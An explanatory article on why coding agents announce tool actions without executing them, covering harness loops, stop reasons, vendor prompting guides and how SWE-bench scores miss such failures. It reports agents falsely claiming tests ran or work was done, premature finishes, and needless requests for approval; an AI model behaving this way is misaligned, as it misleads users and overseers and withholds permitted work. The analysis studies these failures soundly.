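# Why language-model agents announce actions without executing them, and how coding benchmarks measure it

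## How a coding agent acts, and what it means to announce an action without executing it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to read files, edit them and run commands, often with little supervision. Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. The model acts on the project only through a surrounding program, the harness, which executes any part of the model's output that has the form of a tool call. Describing an action in prose, however precisely, changes nothing in the project.

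This division of labour means that an agent can fail by describing an action without executing it. The agent writes that it will now run the tests, asks whether it should, or tells the user which command to run, then ends its output without a tool call, so the harness has nothing to execute. In an interactive product, the work stops until somebody types another message, but an automated evaluation has nobody to type one, and the run may be over.

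### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, works. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the user's request, a note on the working directory and tool definitions. Each definition gives a tool's name, purpose and arguments; the shell tool's definition, for example, requires a command and also lists a working directory and a time limit. The model then generates a response, which may contain text, a tool call or both. If the response contains a call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without a tool call. Bolin calls that message a termination state and notes that it may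 be a question rather than an answer.

Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's request to that closing message. Other writers use the word for a single model response. In this narrower sense, a text-only turn is a response that contains text but no tool call.

Many model providers also return a stop reason, a field that records why generation ended. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values, including "tool_use", which means that the model has called a tool and is waiting for the result, and "end_turn", which means that it has completed its response. The sample loop on that page runs the tools and queries the model again as long as the value is "tool_use", and otherwise returns the response as final without inspecting its text. *Agent Loop*, from the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, describes "end turn" as the normal successful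 way for a loop to finish. A harness built like this ends the run on "end_turn" whether the model has promised to run the tests or reported that they passed.

The stop reason distinguishes a text-only turn from a truncated one. If the model reaches its output limit halfway through writing a tool call, the field reads "max_tokens", and Anthropic advises developers to retry with a higher limit. The stop reason is less informative about why a model ended its turn. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes returns an empty response right after a tool result, and says one common cause is that developers insert their own text after every result. The conversation then has a user message after each tool use, and the model continues the pattern by ending its turn. So when a model stops depends partly on how the harness has structured the conversation, and an "end_turn" is weak evidence that the work is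 finished.

Some harnesses apply a different rule. In one type of session in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, the model must message the user through a dedicated tool. When it produces a text-only turn instead, the software intercepts the text and prompts the model to resend it through the tool.

### One sentence, with and without a call

An invented example shows how small the difference is. A project contains a date parser, and one of its tests, for leap days, fails. The agent has read the parser and changed a line. Its next response could be either of these:

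```
Response A
  text         I'll run the tests now.
  tool call    shell: pytest tests/test_dates.py
  stop reason  tool_use

Response B
  text         I'll run the tests now.
  tool call    none
  stop reason  end_turn
```

Responses A and B show the user the same sentence, but the harness runs the tests and returns the outcome only after response A. If the leap-day test still fails, the model has the error message in its next prompt and can revise the edit. After response B, the model receives no test outcome and no next prompt.

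Response B is an unexecuted announcement if the agent doesn't take the announced action later in the run. The table compares it with five other things that could happen at the same point.

| What the agent produces | What is wrong | Term |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll run the tests now." | No call accompanies or follows it | Unexecuted announcement |
| "Should I run the tests?" | The agent could have run them | Hand-back, as a question |
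| "Run pytest to check the fix." | The agent had a shell of its own | Hand-back, as a recommendation |
| "The leap-day bug is fixed." | The test still fails | Premature finish |
| "I ran the tests and they pass." | No test ran | Execution hallucination |
| A call to run tests/test_date.py | The file does not exist | Ungrounded call |

A hand-back returns control to the user while work remains that the agent could do. It is only sometimes a fault, since few users want to approve a test run but most would want to approve the deletion of a database. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of complaints about agents from 163,487 Reddit posts. It includes "over-escalation", where the agent asks for confirmation when it should clearly have gone ahead, and "under-escalation", where it goes ahead when it should have asked. Of the 6,623 failures their classifier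 found, 81 were over-escalation, 276 were under-escalation, and 301 were "premature termination", which covers several rows of the table because it includes both handing back unfinished work and stopping at an arbitrary point. These figures count complaints, so they are a poor measure of how often each failure occurs. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the one from Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03).

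### What users report

Anecdotes on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, show the behaviour in ordinary use, though several concern models from 2025. In the thread *Gemini sometimes terminates without going to the code generation stage*, a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro says the model writes a good plan, ends with "I will now prepare the code changes" and then stops. The user guesses that this happens about one time in five, and that replying "please, go ahead" makes the agent continue. The user who opened the thread *Cursor 2.0* had to prompt the agent to continue every three to five minutes.

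*Auto mode occasionally cannot edit files unless repeatedly instructed to do so* reports an example of the recommending form. The agent printed blocks of code in the chat and edited the files only after three reminders. The user had begun the conversation by asking for analysis only. *GPT5 bug after several requests stops working properly*, a long thread on GPT-5, links the behaviour to the length of the conversation. In a new chat the agent would work through ten items without a pause, but after roughly 100,000 tokens it would do one item, name the next and stop.

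Posters in the threads disagree about the cause. One commenter in the *Cursor 2.0* thread blames OpenAI's model, although the original poster named Anthropic's Sonnet, under a setting that chooses the model automatically. In *Gemini-2.5 pro model chat stopped with no reason*, Cursor's staff said the fault was on Google's side, and another user replied that GPT-5 did the same thing and worse. Users can see the product's screen but not the model's raw output or what the harness did with it, so their reports are poor evidence of the cause, though they are good evidence that the behaviour occurs across several models.

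### Three things it is not

A premature finish declares the task complete when it is not, whereas an agent that announces its next step indicates that work remains. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 339 false or unsupported claims from real sessions, each of which the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged it. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a contributor's own copy.

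The term "execution hallucination" comes from a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, who define it as an agent's claim to have completed a step that it never performed or accomplished. The difference from an announcement is one of tense. "I ran the tests" is false at the moment the model produces it, and anyone with the log can show that it is. "I'll run the tests now" is a statement about the future, and only the end of the run leaves it unfulfilled. (Lin and colleagues blur their own definition somewhat, since the two subtypes they list, choosing a wrong tool and filling in wrong parameters, are mistakes in making a call and need not involve any claim about the past.)

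*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without having executed any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs. Much of this came from the harness, which read actions out of plain text and gave priority to any line that began with "Final Answer". When a model wrote both an action and a final answer in one response, instead of waiting for the action's result, the harness ended the run without executing the action.

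Real cases can mix unexecuted announcements with false claims about work. In *GPT 5 responds with report back when done*, a Cursor user describes an agent that says it has started a large task and will report back, after which the thread ends. The promise to report back is an unexecuted announcement, and the claim that work has started is false. In *Cursor Pro Agent Mode falsely says code was modified*, the agent either explained a change without making it or said it had made edits that did not exist. Cursor's staff traced both behaviors to a known bug in which the screen showed the mode that lets the agent edit files, but the server sent the model instructions for the mode that only answers questions.

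An ungrounded call is a real tool call that rests on a false assumption about the project, such as a path or module that does not exist; a malformed call breaks the tool's own format. In *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), every proposed action *a* presupposes a set of conditions φ(*a*), and the call counts as hallucinated in state *s* if at least one of those conditions is false in *s*. In 4,398 recorded runs, the study confirmed 9,595 such calls out of 120,801. Most involved files (43%) or Python modules and symbols (42%), and another 13% broke the tool's schema. The loop continues after these errors because the harness returns an error message, which the model reads. When the agent does recover from a failed command, it needs a median of three further steps. A text-only turn produces no error message, and because it contains no action, a checker like StateMirror has nothing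 to inspect.

### What a benchmark score records

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, scores only the final code. Its original version contains 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. For each issue, the agent must produce a patch, a list of changes to the code. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* explains that the evaluation software applies the patch to the repository and runs the project's tests. *UTBoost* (2025) names the two groups of tests: FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which fail before the fix and should pass after it, and PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed before and must still pass. SWE-bench's public leaderboard reports the percentage of issues resolved.

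This method suits the present subject because it gives an agent no credit for merely describing work. Scores based on the wording of an answer can give such credit. Gurram scored 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that rarely executed its tools, in two ways. A rule that looked for words from a reference text in the answer gave it 63.4%, while a validator that checked the executed calls, among other things, gave it 5.6%.

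The SWE-bench score does not separate failures by cause. An issue counts as unresolved whether the agent announced its first edit and stopped, leaving an empty patch, or edited the wrong function, though a developer would repair these two agents in quite different ways. The evaluation software's summary lists empty patches separately, which helps a little, but an agent that searched the code until its budget ran out may also leave an empty patch. The empty-patch count also leaves out late announcements. Response B in the example came after an edit, so its patch is not empty. If that edit is right, SWE-bench marks the issue as resolved even though the agent never ran the tests it promised to run. If the edit is wrong, the issue looks like an ordinary failed repair.

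nilenso's *Reference Tables* give an idea of how much a single percentage can mix together. They cover 730 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, for two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 43.7% of them and GPT-5 resolved 36.3%, which looks like a clear difference in the ability to repair code. But GPT-5 never submitted a patch on 107 tasks, against 12 for Sonnet. Among the tasks with a submission the rates are about 44% and 43%. The tasks without one may have been harder, so the second comparison is not simply the fairer one, and nilenso attributes the missing submissions to errors, not to announcements. Still, most of the gap lies between agents that delivered something and agents that did not. To find out how many runs ended in an unexecuted announcement, somebody has to go through the trajectories, the full records of messages, calls and results.

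### Candidate causes

Researchers, vendors and users have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be true. Training on conversations may teach a model to end responses with a plan, an offer or a question. Instructions to keep the user informed may lead the model to write progress messages, or preambles, which end the run if no tool call comes with them. The harness may treat every text-only turn as final, where another harness would automatically send a message telling the model to continue. The software that serves the model may lose a tool call that the model wrote. Or the model may internally represent that it needs a tool but still fail to produce the call.

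## Work handed back to the user: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and the instruction to keep going

In late 2023, users of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo noticed that it often replaced part of the code they had asked for with a comment such as "add logic here". They called this laziness. Unlike an agent that announces an action without executing it, the model did produce an edit, but the effect was similar because it described work it could have done and left that work to the user.

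### GPT-4 Turbo and the missing code

Aider, an open-source coding assistant, sends a user's files to a language model and applies the edits that the model writes. Its developer wanted to count lazy edits, but in the tool's existing test set of 133 short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was lazy on only the two or three with the most code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* introduced a benchmark meant to provoke the behaviour. A script searched nine popular Python projects and found 89 long methods (functions that belong to a class) that never refer to their own object and can therefore move out of the class almost unchanged. In each task, the model has to turn one of these methods into a standalone function and update the calls to it. This is little more than cutting and pasting, but it requires the model to write out a long stretch of existing code, and GPT-4 Turbo tended to write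 something like "include original method body" instead.

The scoring uses Python's syntax tree, the structure that Python builds when it parses a file. The edited file must parse, the new function must have about as many nodes as the old method had, and the class must have shrunk by about the same number. Comments add no nodes, so a function that contains a comment in place of its code fails. The developer describes this as a sanity check, not a rigorous test that the new code is correct.

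Aider ran the benchmark with two edit formats. In the older one, the model writes a block of existing code to search for and a block to replace it with. The newer one is the unified diff, which the version-control program git uses to display changes. It puts a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each added one.

| Model | Search-and-replace blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
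| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 20% | 61% |

With the older format GPT-4 Turbo wrote lazy comments in 12 of the 89 tasks, and with diffs in 4. (The June model could not have scored above 72%, because the other files were too long for it to read.)

The developer's explanation is that a model writing a diff behaves less as if it were talking to a person, because diffs usually go to a program, which cannot fill in a gap. This is plausible because Aider strips the line numbers from the diffs and applies each change as a search and replace, so both formats carry nearly the same information and differ mostly in how the text looks.

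But the scores can't measure that effect. GPT-4 Turbo's result rose by about 36 tasks, from about 18 to about 54, while the number of tasks with lazy comments fell by only eight. Most of the gain must have had another cause, perhaps that aider could apply the edits more reliably. The developer also tried OpenAI's function calls, which wrap the code in a data format called JSON. A program reads those too, yet GPT models edited code worse with them, probably because code inside JSON needs many escape characters. So it may matter that a program reads the output, but the model's familiarity with a format and the difficulty of writing it matter too.

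Users had been sharing prompts that claimed the user was blind, had no hands or would tip $2,000. Adding these claims lowered the score with both formats. Prompts about being tireless and diligent had much less effect than the change of format.

In January 2024 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to be less lazy. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that it did better than its predecessor with search-and-replace blocks but worse with diffs, so whether it was lazier depended on the edit format. The April version was a clearer step back. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* reports that it scored 34% on the refactoring tasks, by far the worst of the GPT-4 Turbo models. On the 133 short exercises it scored 62%, compared with 63 to 66% for the other GPT-4 models. A model can evidently become much more likely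 to skip long problems while losing little of its ability to solve small ones.

### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it expected developers to run the model in an agent loop, where the model could leave the user with far more work than filling in the body of a function. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 recommended adding three reminders to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The persistence reminder instructs the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request, and to end its turn only when it is sure it has done so. Its stated purpose is to stop the model from "prematurely yielding control back to the user". The tool-use reminder instructs the model to read files when it is unsure of their content instead of guessing. The third reminder, which is optional, instructs it to plan in writing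 before each tool call and reflect on the result afterwards.

OpenAI reports that the three instructions together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench, by "close to 20%". It says they changed the model from "a chatbot-like state" to a "much more 'eager' agent".

That is a large gain for a few lines of text, but OpenAI does not specify whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems in OpenAI's harness. If that score includes the reminders, a gain of 20 points implies a score of about 35% without them, whereas a relative gain of 20% implies about 46%. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a later edition of the guide, repeats the sentence without clarifying it.

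The figure also covers all three reminders, and only one of them is about persistence. OpenAI tested planning separately and found that it raised the pass rate by 4%, again without saying whether this meant percent or percentage points. If the effects add up, most of the gain came from the other two reminders. But the effects may well not add up, and the tool-use reminder targets a different failure, guessing at the contents of files. A count of the runs that ended early with and without the persistence reminder would settle the matter, but OpenAI's guide doesn't include one. The guide shows that the instructions helped GPT-4.1 solve more problems in one harness, but not how many of those problems the model had previously abandoned.

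The guide also prints the full prompt behind OpenAI's best score, which is much longer than the three reminders and includes an eight-step workflow and repeated demands for testing. For cases where the model says it is going to make a tool call, the prompt includes the instruction "make sure you ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn". OpenAI probably added this because the failure had occurred, but it doesn't report how often.

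A sample response printed after the prompt shows the intended behaviour. The user's whole bug report is "Typerror...". The response begins with an objection that this is too vague to start debugging, where a chatbot would probably stop and ask for details. It then gives a plan, proposes listing the contents of the project directory, and includes a tool call that does so.

Developers also encountered the opposite case. In the forum thread *GPT-4.1 sometimes says “One moment…” / “Hang tight…” but never calls a tool*, a developer who had given the model about ten tools reports that calls usually worked, but that the model sometimes only promised to act. In one response, it told a user with a missing network drive that it would look for a way to restore it and added "One moment please!" without calling a tool.

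### The Copilot prompt

OpenAI's line about announced calls spread through *4.1 Beast Mode v3.1*, a prompt that developers copied widely for using GPT-4.1 in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The prompt repeats the line word for word and adds that if the model writes "Next I will do X" or "Now I will do Y", it must do that thing "instead of just saying that you will do it". The prompt also requires a to-do list, and after checking off an item, the model must go on to the next one without asking the user what to do.

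The wording shows that its writer considered unexecuted announcements a problem worth several sentences, but the prompt comes with no measurements. Parts of it may also work against each other. It instructs the model to announce every tool call in a sentence beforehand, which creates more occasions to announce something and stop. OpenAI later advised developers to remove such requests from prompts for its Codex models. The prompt also instructs the model to find the first unfinished item and carry on from there when the user types "resume" or "continue", so the writer presumably expected some runs to stop despite the other instructions.

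### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI kept the persistence reminder for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and made it stricter. In its guide to the model, OpenAI adds that GPT-5 should never hand work back to the user because it is uncertain, and should not ask the user to confirm its assumptions. It should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document the choice afterwards. OpenAI limits this advice according to the risk of the action. It should take much less uncertainty for the model to check with the user before deleting files than before searching them, and much less before making a payment than before searching for products.

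The guide also reports that when Cursor tested GPT-5 before release, the model occasionally deferred to the user for clarification or next steps, which slowed down longer tasks. Cursor's revised prompt told the model to make changes without asking and explained that the editor would show its edits as proposals, which the user could reject. The explanation gives the model a reason to go ahead, since the user can reject a wrong edit with one click. Cursor found that the prompt improved performance on longer tasks, but the guide doesn't report the effects of the instruction and the explanation separately.

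OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warns that the new model may still stop before it reaches a complete solution on long tasks, and supplies a block of prompt text on persistence to prevent this. The block tells the model to be "extremely biased for action". If the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, the model should also do x, so that the user doesn't have to reply "please do it". A separate block on progress updates tells the model not to mention an optional check, such as running the tests, unless it will perform the check in the same session. If the model drops a check it has mentioned, it must give a reason.

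OpenAI then changed its general advice about prompts. Its *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting afresh with the shortest prompt that works, since older prompts often describe the process in more detail than the model needs. It reserves words like "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. For judgment calls, such as whether to ask the user or keep working, it prefers decision rules, such as asking only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create a meaningful risk. This advice would replace absolute rules like the GPT-5 instruction never to hand work back when uncertain.

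With GPT-5.6, the worry had partly reversed, from the model doing too little to it doing too much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a model that can be proactive and persistent, and advises developers to define which actions each request authorises. If the user asks it to explain, review or diagnose something, the model should report back without making changes. If the user asks for a fix, it can make local edits and run tests without further permission, but it needs confirmation for purchases, destructive actions and writes to outside systems. Under this policy, the model would answer "should we do x?" without doing x, which reverses the advice for GPT-5.1.

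OpenAI also found that repeating "ask first" or "wait for approval" in a prompt can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected steps. In a sample of internal coding runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut token use by 41 to 66%. OpenAI had reported that adding instructions improved GPT-4.1's performance. The two results are compatible because the leaner prompts mainly dropped repetition, but a developer can't assume that a persistence instruction tuned for one model will help the next.

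OpenAI's newest guidance, *Using GPT-6.2*, brings back the instruction to keep going, at length. According to the guide, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The suggested prompt instructs the model not to end with a suggested next step, a plan, a request for a routine decision, or instructions for the user to carry out. If its final response is one of these, the model should take the steps itself, provided it has authorisation. It should stop only for a significant change of scope, a concrete obstacle, a decision that belongs to the user, or an irreversible or destructive action. OpenAI also describes a tool that, unlike a prompt alone, lets the model ask the user a question without ending the run and continue with work that does not depend on the answer.

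### Suggesting a change and making it

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that if a user writes "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made, whereas "Change this function to improve its performance" gets an edit. On this account, some hand-backs happen because the model took the request literally, and the model has done nothing wrong. The Cursor user who had to remind the agent three times before it edited any files, for example, had begun by asking for analysis.

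Anthropic offers developers two opposite blocks of text for the system prompt. Under the first, Claude should infer the most useful action and proceed when the user's intent is unclear. Under the second, Claude should respond to an ambiguous request with research and recommendations, and change files only when explicitly instructed. Whether a recommendation counts as a failure therefore depends on which block the developer chose, which an evaluator who sees only the transcript may not know.

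Models can also stop early for reasons unrelated to ambiguous wording. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* notes, under the heading "Rare cases of early stopping", that deep into a long session the model can occasionally end its turn with a text such as "I'll now run X" and no tool call, or ask for permission when it already has enough to proceed. Replying "continue" is enough to restart it. Automated pipelines have nobody to send that reply, so Anthropic supplies a reminder to add to the prompt.

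The next version had the same problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that on complex tasks without a user present, the model sometimes writes "Next, I'll …" or "Shall I apply this?" and stops, even though the original request already covered the step. The recommended text tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending its turn and, if that paragraph is a plan, a question, a list of next steps or a promise, to do the work immediately with tool calls. A second block states the rule more briefly: "A step you have decided on is something to run, not to announce". Anthropic's text is similar to OpenAI's list for GPT-6.2. Both companies have moved from generally asking the model to keep going towards describing the endings they want it to catch.

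Anthropic keeps an exception for users who are asking a question or thinking aloud, and says they should get an assessment and no fix. It also warns that its first block can make the model less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous, and advises developers to test for this because a wrong guess can also cause problems. Its documentation for current models still covers early stopping. The guide to Claude Fable 5.2 has advice on finishing long tasks, and the one for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 covers early stopping in long agent prompts.

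### Does training on conversations explain it?

OpenAI's phrase "chatbot-like state" suggests an explanation that its guide does not spell out. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on people's ratings of its responses. In a conversation, every response passes the turn to the user. Ending with a plan, an offer or a question is often good, because the user can answer in seconds and may well want a say. If raters reward such endings, the model learns to produce them and may keep producing them in an agent loop, where they stop the work.

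A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same agent tasks, add conversations to the training of only one, and count how often each ends a turn with work unfinished. If the two rates were the same, the explanation would be wrong. None of the vendors' guides reports such an experiment, so the evidence is indirect.

The best evidence is Anthropic's remark that much of the effect of its prompt block for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from the opening, which tells the model that the user is not watching and cannot answer. This information should matter a great deal if the model stops because it treats the situation as a conversation, but make little difference if it stops because it was unable to write the next call or because software lost the call. However, Anthropic gives no figures, and the same opening sentence also warns that questions will block the work, which is close to an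 instruction not to ask them. Aider's result with diffs also fits the conversation explanation, with the reservations already mentioned.

The drop in this behaviour after an instruction is limited evidence about its cause, because a prompt can override a habit whatever its origin. Telling a model to "keep going" would also help if it had stopped because the request was unclear, which is the condition OpenAI names for GPT-6.2.

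A habit learned from chat does not easily explain why Anthropic reports the failure in Claude Fable 5 deep into long sessions, since such a habit should be strongest near the start, when the exchange still looks like a chat. Part of the reason could be that longer sessions give the model more chances to stop early. Suppose a model wrongly ends its turn after one response in a thousand, at any point in a session. It will then stop early in about 1% of sessions that need ten responses and about 39% of those that need 500. Users will associate the problem with long sessions even though the risk per response is constant. Checking whether that risk actually rises during a session would require the failure rate per response at different depths, which Anthropic does not give.

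Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it responds, also matters. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 sometimes ended runs too early at the minimal setting, and the company recommends raising the effort to make both GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 more persistent. Changing the setting doesn't change the model's training, so training on conversations can't be the whole explanation. Such training could still contribute if a model that thinks longer is more likely to notice unfinished work before it ends its turn.

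## Progress messages that end the run: OpenAI's Codex models

Developers add persistence instructions to keep an agent working. They also commonly ask the agent to tell the user what it is about to do, but according to OpenAI, this request could make its Codex models, versions of GPT-5 trained specifically for coding agents, stop before finishing the task.

### How a progress message ends the turn

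A large coding task can take an agent many minutes, and a user who sees nothing in that time can't tell whether the work is going in the right direction. Developers therefore ask for preambles, which are short messages before or between tool calls. Suppose the prompt in the leap-day example asks for them. The model writes "I'll run the tests now" as an ordinary assistant message, the same type of output it uses for its closing report. If it then ends its response without a tool call, the harness treats the message as the closing report and returns control to the user.

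The loop stops because the call is missing, so a preamble followed by a call would do no harm. OpenAI doesn't explain why asking for preambles would make a model leave out the call, but the model's training is a likely reason. In *Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models*, Cursor notes that these models cannot "talk" normally until the end of a turn. If a model has learned in training that a message to the user always comes last, the most probable continuation after a preamble is to end the response.

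In this explanation, the habit would come from agent training rather than from training on conversations. During agent training, the model would have made long series of tool calls without ever writing a message between them. Such a model should be able to work for hours as long as nothing prompts it to write one.

### OpenAI's advice for the Codex models

The main principle of OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (September 2025) is "less is more". OpenAI's own prompt for GPT-5-Codex uses about 40% as many tokens as its prompt for GPT-5. The guide advises developers to remove any request for preambles, because the model does not support them and asking for them "will lead to the model stopping early". The same advice applies to GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex.

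A later guide from OpenAI extends the warning to requests for an upfront plan or any other status update, which "can cause the model to stop abruptly". *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* repeats this among its steps for adapting a harness. But further down, both pages explain how to prompt GPT-5.3-Codex for progress messages, because it writes its own, unlike earlier models. The instruction to remove such requests is probably left over from those models, but a developer who reads only the list of steps will apply it to GPT-5.3-Codex.

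All this is vendor guidance, and OpenAI has not published a stopping rate to support it. The wording has also weakened, from "will lead to" and "will likely result in" in the 2025 guide to "can cause" in the later pages.

Cursor has come closest to testing the claim. When it adapted its harness to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it removed everything in the prompt about communicating with the user during a turn and found that the final code improved. However, it gives no figure and doesn't mention whether fewer runs stopped early. The improvement may simply have come from the shorter prompt. Cursor also worked closely with OpenAI on these changes, so its account is not fully independent.

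GPT-5-Codex's performance on Cursor's internal benchmark fell by 30% when Cursor discarded the model's reasoning traces, the notes that a model writes for itself between tool calls. A similar comparison for preambles should be feasible.

Cursor also found that an instruction unrelated to preambles could end a run. When told to preserve tokens and not be wasteful, Codex sometimes stopped with a message that it was not supposed to waste tokens and that the task wasn't worth continuing. A developer who saw only the unfinished work might not have been able to tell this from an unexecuted announcement, although the model had not announced any action.

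### Ways to inform the user without ending the turn

OpenAI kept users of the older Codex models informed through a separate summarizer, which produces progress updates for the harness to display while the model works. Cursor shows users similar summaries of the model's reasoning. Cursor asks for one or two sentences, and only when the model discovers something or changes its approach, so that users can spot a mistaken approach early without seeing so many updates that they stop reading.

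The model presents its plan by calling a tool, and the harness updates a list in which each step is pending, in progress or completed. Because the model has made a tool call, the loop continues. Under the prompt in OpenAI's later guide, the model must present plans only through this tool and must not message the user about them during a turn.

Requests for permission can work in the same way. If a command needs access beyond the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally runs commands, the model sends the command with one parameter that requests wider permissions and another that gives a one-sentence justification. OpenAI instructs the model in its prompt not to message the user first. The user still decides, but the harness already has the command and can run it once the user agrees. If the model instead asked "Should I install the package?" in a message, the turn would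 end and the model would have to write the command later.

Like the GPT-5.1 guide, the later prompt is meant to prevent promises that the model won't keep. Under its "promise discipline" rule, the model should label any tests or broad refactoring that it won't do now as optional next steps. Before finishing, it must mark everything it said it would do as done, blocked or cancelled. Yet both Codex prompts also tell the model to offer next steps such as tests, commits or a build in its closing message. An agent that follows this advice may recommend tests that it could have run itself, so the prompt may be the reason it sometimes hands work back to the user.

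### The "phase" field

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a way to distinguish a progress message from a final answer. In the Responses API, the interface through which developers' programs exchange data with OpenAI's models, each assistant message can now carry a field called "phase". Its value is "commentary" for a progress message, "final_answer" for the closing one, or null. The announcement from the leap-day example would look like this:

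```
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "phase": "commentary",
  "content": "I'll run the tests now."
}
```

The model sets the value when it writes the message. The harness must store it and send it back unchanged with the rest of the history, because the model knows about earlier steps only through what the next request contains. If a developer keeps the text of old messages but drops the field, the model has to guess which were progress notes and which were answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* warns that preambles can then be mistaken for final answers, and advises anyone who sees this happen with GPT-5.4 to check first whether the harness preserves the field.

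Developers can avoid the problem by sending only a reference to the previous response and letting OpenAI's server keep the history. But Bolin explains that Codex CLI resends the whole conversation with each request, partly to support customers who don't allow OpenAI to retain their data. A harness that does the same has to copy the field itself. Programs that still use Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, can't send the field at all, according to the *GPT-5.4 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

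OpenAI's requirements differ by model:

| Model | Source of progress updates | "phase" field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.2-Codex | A separate summarizer | Not supported |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The model itself | Required |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | The model itself | Optional, but strongly recommended for long or tool-heavy runs |

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns of "significant performance degradation" if the field is missing. For GPT-5.4, it says the field helps in the "small number" of long or tool-heavy workflows where the confusion occurs. That phrase is the only indication of frequency in these guides, and OpenAI gives no percentage.

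The field doesn't force the model to add a tool call, but it could help a harness detect a missing one. If a response contains only a message marked "commentary", the label shows that the model had not reached its final answer, which the stop reason doesn't show. The harness could then query the model again. OpenAI's guides don't recommend this, and it would work only if the model labels its messages correctly.

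### Models that report progress and keep working

GPT-5.3-Codex is the best evidence that preambles don't necessarily cause early stopping. OpenAI tuned it to acknowledge the request and outline a plan first, then send an update every one to three steps, and never go more than six steps or ten tool calls without one. If writing to the user were enough to end a run, a model that sends updates this often could hardly complete a long task.

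OpenAI even lists preambles as an advantage of GPT-5.4. It reports, again without figures, that the model calls tools more accurately and succeeds more often overall when it explains the reason for each call. In one sample prompt for coding agents, OpenAI asks for updates roughly every 30 seconds, including one before the agent explores the project and one before it edits a file. It tells the agent to send these updates in the commentary channel and says they "are not final answers".

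OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends a preamble for multi-step tasks because the model may otherwise think for some time before the user sees anything. The preamble describes what the model is about to do. According to OpenAI, the model then continues from the same point once the tool results arrive.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* omits the earlier warning about preambles. It still describes early stops, but attributes them to GPT-6 Astra's greater tendency to ask questions when the answer could materially change the result.

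Within about a year, OpenAI went from forbidding progress messages in its coding models to recommending them. The most likely reason is that training and the "phase" field give newer models a recognised way to write a message that isn't the last one. But these models differ from GPT-5-Codex in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that changes only the treatment of progress messages.

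### Training a voice agent when to acknowledge a request

OpenAI gives few details of how it trained its models to send progress messages. Alibaba describes one method in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a technical report on a model for voice agents. A long silence on the phone while a tool runs is awkward, so the agent may need to say that it is starting work. But callers will soon tire of an agent that says "let me check that" before every tool call.

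Alibaba trains the model in simulated services, such as an airline desk, each with tools, a database and written policies. Another language model plays the customer. Each turn in which the agent calls a tool has a label that makes an acknowledgement required, disallowed or optional. The pipeline converts broader rules into these labels. For example, if the rule is to acknowledge only the first call, and the agent has to search for a flight and then place a hold on a fare, the search would be labelled "required" and the hold "disallowed".

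An evaluator checks whether the acknowledgement comes in the right place. If it does, the evaluator also checks its length and whether it repeats earlier wording, stays in the language of the conversation, or reveals technical details. The agent may say it is starting work but must not claim success before the task is complete. It loses reward for premature promises and repeated filler. The evaluator also identifies the first acknowledgement and the first substantive answer separately, much as "phase" separates commentary from a final answer.

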